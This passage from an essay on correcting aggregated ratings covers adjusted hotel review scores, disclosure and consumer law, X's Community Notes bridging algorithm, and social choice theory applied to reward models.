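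Reviewers have the best claim to say what they meant. A site could show a reviewer how it has classified her complaint and let her correct the classification. But she knows nothing about the guests who didn't leave reviews, and she has no special authority to decide how much other people's reviews should count.

A reader who can turn the correction on or off can fairly choose what to believe, and nobody has to justify that choice to her. Her choice affects a hotel's owner only slightly, but the site's choice of default affects him a great deal.

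An AI that decides case by case does worst. If it lowers one score because the reviews "seem inflated" and leaves another alone, there is no rule to publish in advance, and an owner has little basis for disputing the change. Its standards can also shift with an update, as when a new version of one AI judge marked the same essays 133 points lower. An AI can still help apply a rule that people have chosen, for example by finding reviews that mention the front desk asking for a review, provided someone checks a sample of its decisions.

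### Labels, switches and defaults

The simplest disclosure is a label, such as "adjusted" beside the 4.0. Readers who see it know not to treat the score as a plain average, but they don't know what changed or by how much, so they can't undo the adjustment. Quan and Shen, who found that hotel summaries were more positive than the reviews, warn that disclosure alone may not solve the problem. Readers who see the label "written by AI" still can't tell which details, such as the quality of the breakfast, the summary overstates.

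A switch lets readers see the score without the correction. It gives them more choice than a label does, but it helps only those who notice it and understand what it does.

Readers learn the most when the site shows both results, as in "Average of guests who rated: 4.3. Our estimate for all guests: 4.0." Each number is accurately labeled, and readers can see the size of the correction. But showing both adds clutter, and the site must still sort its search results by one of the two.

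Most people will read only the headline figure. In Dai and colleagues' survey of restaurant-goers, nearly everyone used the average rating, while far fewer looked at anything subtler. Arena's text ranking and Compar:IA both show the style-adjusted version by default. If most visitors never change that setting, as is probably the case, whoever sets the default decides for them whether they see a corrected figure.

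This is a good objection to treating disclosure as a substitute for legitimacy, but not to disclosure itself. The raw average is also a default, and it has no special claim to neutrality if the site sorts hotels by it and readers take it as a measure of quality. The site could sensibly keep the raw average as the headline figure until the corrected figure has proved better at predicting new ratings from guests whom nobody selected. It could then explain both figures to a random sample of travellers and hotel owners and ask which should come first. Their answer would carry more authority than a guess about what readers want.

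### What the law requires

American law barely addresses corrections themselves, but it limits how a site can describe them. The FTC's rule on consumer reviews took full effect in October 2024. Its text, attached to the FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025), forbids a business that has suppressed reviews of its products because they were negative to claim that the reviews it displays are all or most of those submitted. A business may withhold reviews under criteria that it applies equally to positive and negative ones. For example, it may leave out reviews that it reasonably believes are fake, or content that discriminates by race or gender. So the law permits something like Goodin's laundering, within limits. The rule also forbids a company to present a review site that it controls as independent. Civil penalties can reach $53,088 per violation.

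The rule doesn't expressly cover a site that displays every review and changes only their weights in the average, but the FTC's general standard on deception still applies. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, a law firm's summary, describes deception as a material claim, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and affect what they do. Printing 4.0 under "average guest rating" when guests averaged 4.3 would probably be deceptive by that standard, but labeling it "our estimate of what all guests thought" probably wouldn't be if the site had evidence for the estimate. Changing what a reviewer said is riskier, because the FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* treat an advertisement as deceptive if it quotes a critic's review without fairly reflecting the review's substance.

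When the review rule requires a disclosure, such as a manager's connection to the business, consumers must be unable to miss it. A notice that appears only after someone clicks a link or hovers over an icon doesn't count. The rule doesn't require a disclosure for a corrected average, but its standard is worth borrowing, and a notice hidden behind a small "i" beside the 4.0 wouldn't meet it.

EFF opposed a proposed FTC (2026) policy statement that would go further. Under it, AI companies that distort outputs to serve undisclosed ideological aims could be deceiving consumers. The FTC sought comments until 31 July. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy*, the draft generally treats errors caused by technical limitations more leniently than deliberate steering, and says that a company can't bury its disclosure in the terms of service.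 BCLP's *CTRL + ALT + Deceive* (2026) notes that all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical. In one example, a developer changes outputs to correct what it believes are "historical injustices in the facts".

The draft assumes that consumers expect truthful and accurate outputs. That assumption doesn't settle whether a review summary must be accurate about the customers' opinions or about the product, so how its heading describes it matters more than any general duty to be accurate.

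The European Union's consumer protection directive 2019/2161 requires traders who display consumer reviews to say whether and how they make sure that reviewers bought or used the product. Sites that let consumers search offers from different sellers must also disclose the main parameters behind their rankings and how important each is relative to the others. If a site ranks hotels partly by a corrected score, the correction would seem to belong in that disclosure. The directive also bans misrepresenting consumer reviews to promote products.

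Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 comes closest to addressing AI aggregators. It bans publishing reviews, or information derived from reviews, in a misleading way. On a natural reading, that includes star averages and AI summaries, so a British site could break the law with a slanted summary even if it displays every review in full underneath. All of these rules restrict what a site tells consumers, but leave the choice of correction largely to the site.

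### When people know the rule

Publicizing a correction has a drawback, because sellers and reviewers respond to rules they know about. Suppose two hotels both deserve a rating of 4.0. One asks only its happy guests for reviews and averages 4.3, while the other doesn't ask for reviews and averages 4.0. The site announces that it will subtract 0.3 from every hotel's rating, so their pages show 4.0 and 3.7. The second hotel can recover its 4.0 by also asking only its happy guests for reviews. Once it does, the correction is exactly right for both hotels, but only because it penalized the second hotel for being honest.

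The site could subtract 0.3 only from hotels that select their reviewers. The honest hotel would then no longer have a reason to copy its rival, but the rival would have a reason to hide that its front desk selects reviewers.

Reviewers can adapt as well. If a site estimates each person's leniency from past ratings, someone can give harsh scores to restaurants he doesn't care about so that his five stars for a friend's restaurant count for more. A secret rule would be harder to exploit, but sellers would probe it, and nobody outside could check whether the operator applied it fairly. A reasonable compromise is to publish how the score works while keeping private the clues that identify fake accounts. The operator can also test the score against ratings from people it picks at random, who can't choose what they rate.

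### Community Notes

The social network X runs the best-documented published correction. In its Community Notes programme, volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The programme began in January 2021 as Birdwatch, when X was called Twitter. At first, the programme recommended a note if at least 84 percent of its ratings were favourable. Raters tend to favour notes from their own political side, so a large enough side could get its notes published without support from the other side.

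Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement, a "bridging" algorithm that rewards agreement between people who usually disagree. It predicts the rating that user $u$ gives note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall tendency to rate notes as helpful and $i_u$ is the rater's leniency. The product $f_u f_n$ measures how well the note's viewpoint matches the rater's, and the algorithm infers both viewpoints from the pattern of ratings. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's helpfulness, and it alone is used as the note's score. In the main version of the model, X publishes a note if $i_n$ is at least 0.40 and $f_n$ is between −0.5 and 0.5, subject to some further checks.

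Suppose 90 raters have viewpoint $f_u = 1$ and 10 have $f_u = -1$, nobody is unusually lenient, and $\mu$ is 0.2. All 90 find note A helpful and all 10 find it unhelpful. Four in five raters on each side find note B helpful. The old rule would have published A, which 90 percent of raters found helpful, and rejected B, which 80 percent found helpful. The new model fits A's ratings with a viewpoint of 0.5 and a helpfulness of only 0.3, because $0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1$ for the 90 raters and $0.2 + 0.3 - 0.5 = 0$ for the other 10. B has a viewpoint of 0 and a helpfulness of 0.6, so X publishes B instead.

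The algorithm also lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that the effect is like starting each note with about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness. If the real ratings average $\bar r$ after allowing for leniency and viewpoint, then with $k$ of them

$$i_n \approx \bar r\,\frac{k}{k+9}.$$

Note B, at 0.6, would need 18 ratings to reach 0.40. Requiring more ratings protects against flukes but delays many good notes. Laprevotte found that about a third of the unpublished notes that failed only on this score had good enough ratings but too few of them.

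The published notes seem to be good. In Wojcik and colleagues' experiments, notes selected by the algorithm improved people's understanding of misleading posts, and people who saw them were less likely to share the posts. Laprevotte cites research in which medical professionals judged 98 percent of notes on COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. But X publishes only about 9 percent of notes, on average 26 hours after the post. Earlier studies found that roughly 80 percent of a post's engagement has happened by the time its note appears.

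Agreement across viewpoints isn't the same as truth, either. If one side is right about a fact and the other won't accept it, the rule withholds the note. This results from choosing agreement as the target, not from an error in the calculation, and someone who wants notes to reach people on both sides can defend that choice.

The correction also depends on which divisions the model includes. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second dimension of disagreement besides left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided raters politically, X had published 71.5 percent of those that also caused little disagreement on the second dimension and 11.7 percent of those that caused the most. They don't conclude that X should have published the rest, since those notes also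 scored lower for helpfulness in the two-dimensional model. But because X's model doesn't include the second dimension, it can't record that a note has support at only one end of it.

Some communities also have little say. X published 7.76 percent of notes in Greek script, compared with 10.85 percent of all notes. When Andreou and Sirivianos held the number of ratings per note constant, the Greek figure rose to 11.68 percent, so the rule itself wasn't biased against Greek notes. The gap came from a shortage of raters, which a fairer formula wouldn't have fixed.

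There is also evidence on how people respond to a published rule. When X switched to the bridging algorithm in February 2022, it told raters with a banner. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared the months before and after the switch. The raters' estimated viewpoints became less sharply divided into two camps, while the share of negative interactions between contributors rose from 32 to 39 percent. Ten independent evaluators scored a sample of later notes higher on average than earlier ones, but with only 160 notes the difference could easily be chance. The study had no comparison group, and other things changed on the platform in the same months.

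Bertani and colleagues suggest that raters may have become more negative because new contributors had to earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that matched the eventual outcome, and finding a flaw takes less effort than checking sources. The timing makes this doubtful, because X introduced that requirement in September 2022, according to *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026). That was the last month of the period in which Bertani and colleagues measured the increase in negativity.

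Alimohammadi and colleagues studied the requirement itself and found signs that it made people conform. The share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6 to 36.2 percent, and those who remained there moved toward the centre. Among 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after the requirement, the correlation between how well a note matched their viewpoint and how they rated it fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

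Bertani and colleagues count less partisan rating as progress, so the same kind of change can look like open-mindedness or like fear of losing privileges. The minority's drift toward the majority fits the second explanation better, but we can't tell from ratings alone why people began rating differently. X could find out more by exempting a random group of raters from the requirement. Rewarding agreement with the outcome is a bad idea in any case, because it creates the conformity that other aggregators are designed to remove.

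Community Notes does well on publicity. X publishes the algorithm and the data so that anyone can audit them, and most of the criticism above depends on that. Inviting outsiders to review a correction isn't enough if they can't see the data. In 2025 Meta, which is testing a similar system, asked its Oversight Board which countries to leave out of an expansion. The Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, published in March 2026, recommended extreme caution in countries whose divisions don't fit a single axis, and delay where Meta can't handle the languages. But Meta had given the Board only high-level figures, in confidence, so the Board couldn't analyse how well the system worked.

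### Voting rules for human feedback

Social choice theorists study how to combine people's preferences into one decision, and they judge voting rules by general conditions called axioms. One axiom, monotonicity, requires that extra support never hurt an option, and Community Notes violates it. Suppose a note's score is exactly at the threshold of 0.40, and one rater is so lenient that the model would predict a rating of 0.7 from her even for a note with zero helpfulness. If she rates this note helpful, her rating counts as 1, but subtracting 0.7 for her leniency leaves only 0.3. Because 0.3 is below the note's score, her support can pull the note under the threshold.

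Laprevotte proposes a rule without this defect. With some safeguards, the rule publishes a note if the evidence for it, on eight measures of support and opposition, is at least as strong as the evidence for at least five notes that X published earlier. In a replay of 857,256 notes, the rule added 35,945 that X hadn't published. Raters picked at random by X found these about as helpful as the notes that only X's rule published (85.8 and 86.5 percent favourable ratings), though less helpful than X's published notes overall (90.8 percent). Under the new rule, a single hostile account could block fewer of the notes it targeted (5.6 percent instead of 24.4 percent), but five friendly accounts could push through more (17.7 percent instead of 4.0 percent).

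*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer et al., 2024) argues that developers should use social choice theory to decide who gives feedback, what kind they give, and how to combine it. The case is strong, because a reward model already follows a voting rule, whether or not anyone chose it. Suppose 51 of 100 raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 49 rank them B, C, A. A beats each rival by 51 votes to 49. But a Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons of each pair ranks B first, because B also beats C by 100 to 0 and so has 149 wins to A's 102.

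A is the majority's favourite, but B is the better compromise, since nobody ranks it last. Neither result comes from a bias in the raters. If the developer never shows anyone answer C, A wins, so the choice of which answers to compare can decide the outcome. A developer ought to make that choice deliberately and disclose it.

Social choice theory is a limited guide. Kenneth Arrow proved in the 1950s that no method of ranking three or more options satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions in every case, so somebody has to decide which condition to give up. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, describes conditions under which current training methods provably violate desirable axioms, but it also says classical social choice misses distinctive features of alignment. Unlike an election, a reward model must score answers that nobody has voted on.

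A fair voting rule, like the examination boards' rater models, does not correct an error that all the raters share. Voting is better suited to choosing a goal, such as whether a chatbot's answers should be brief or thorough, than to finding out whether raters mistake length for accuracy.
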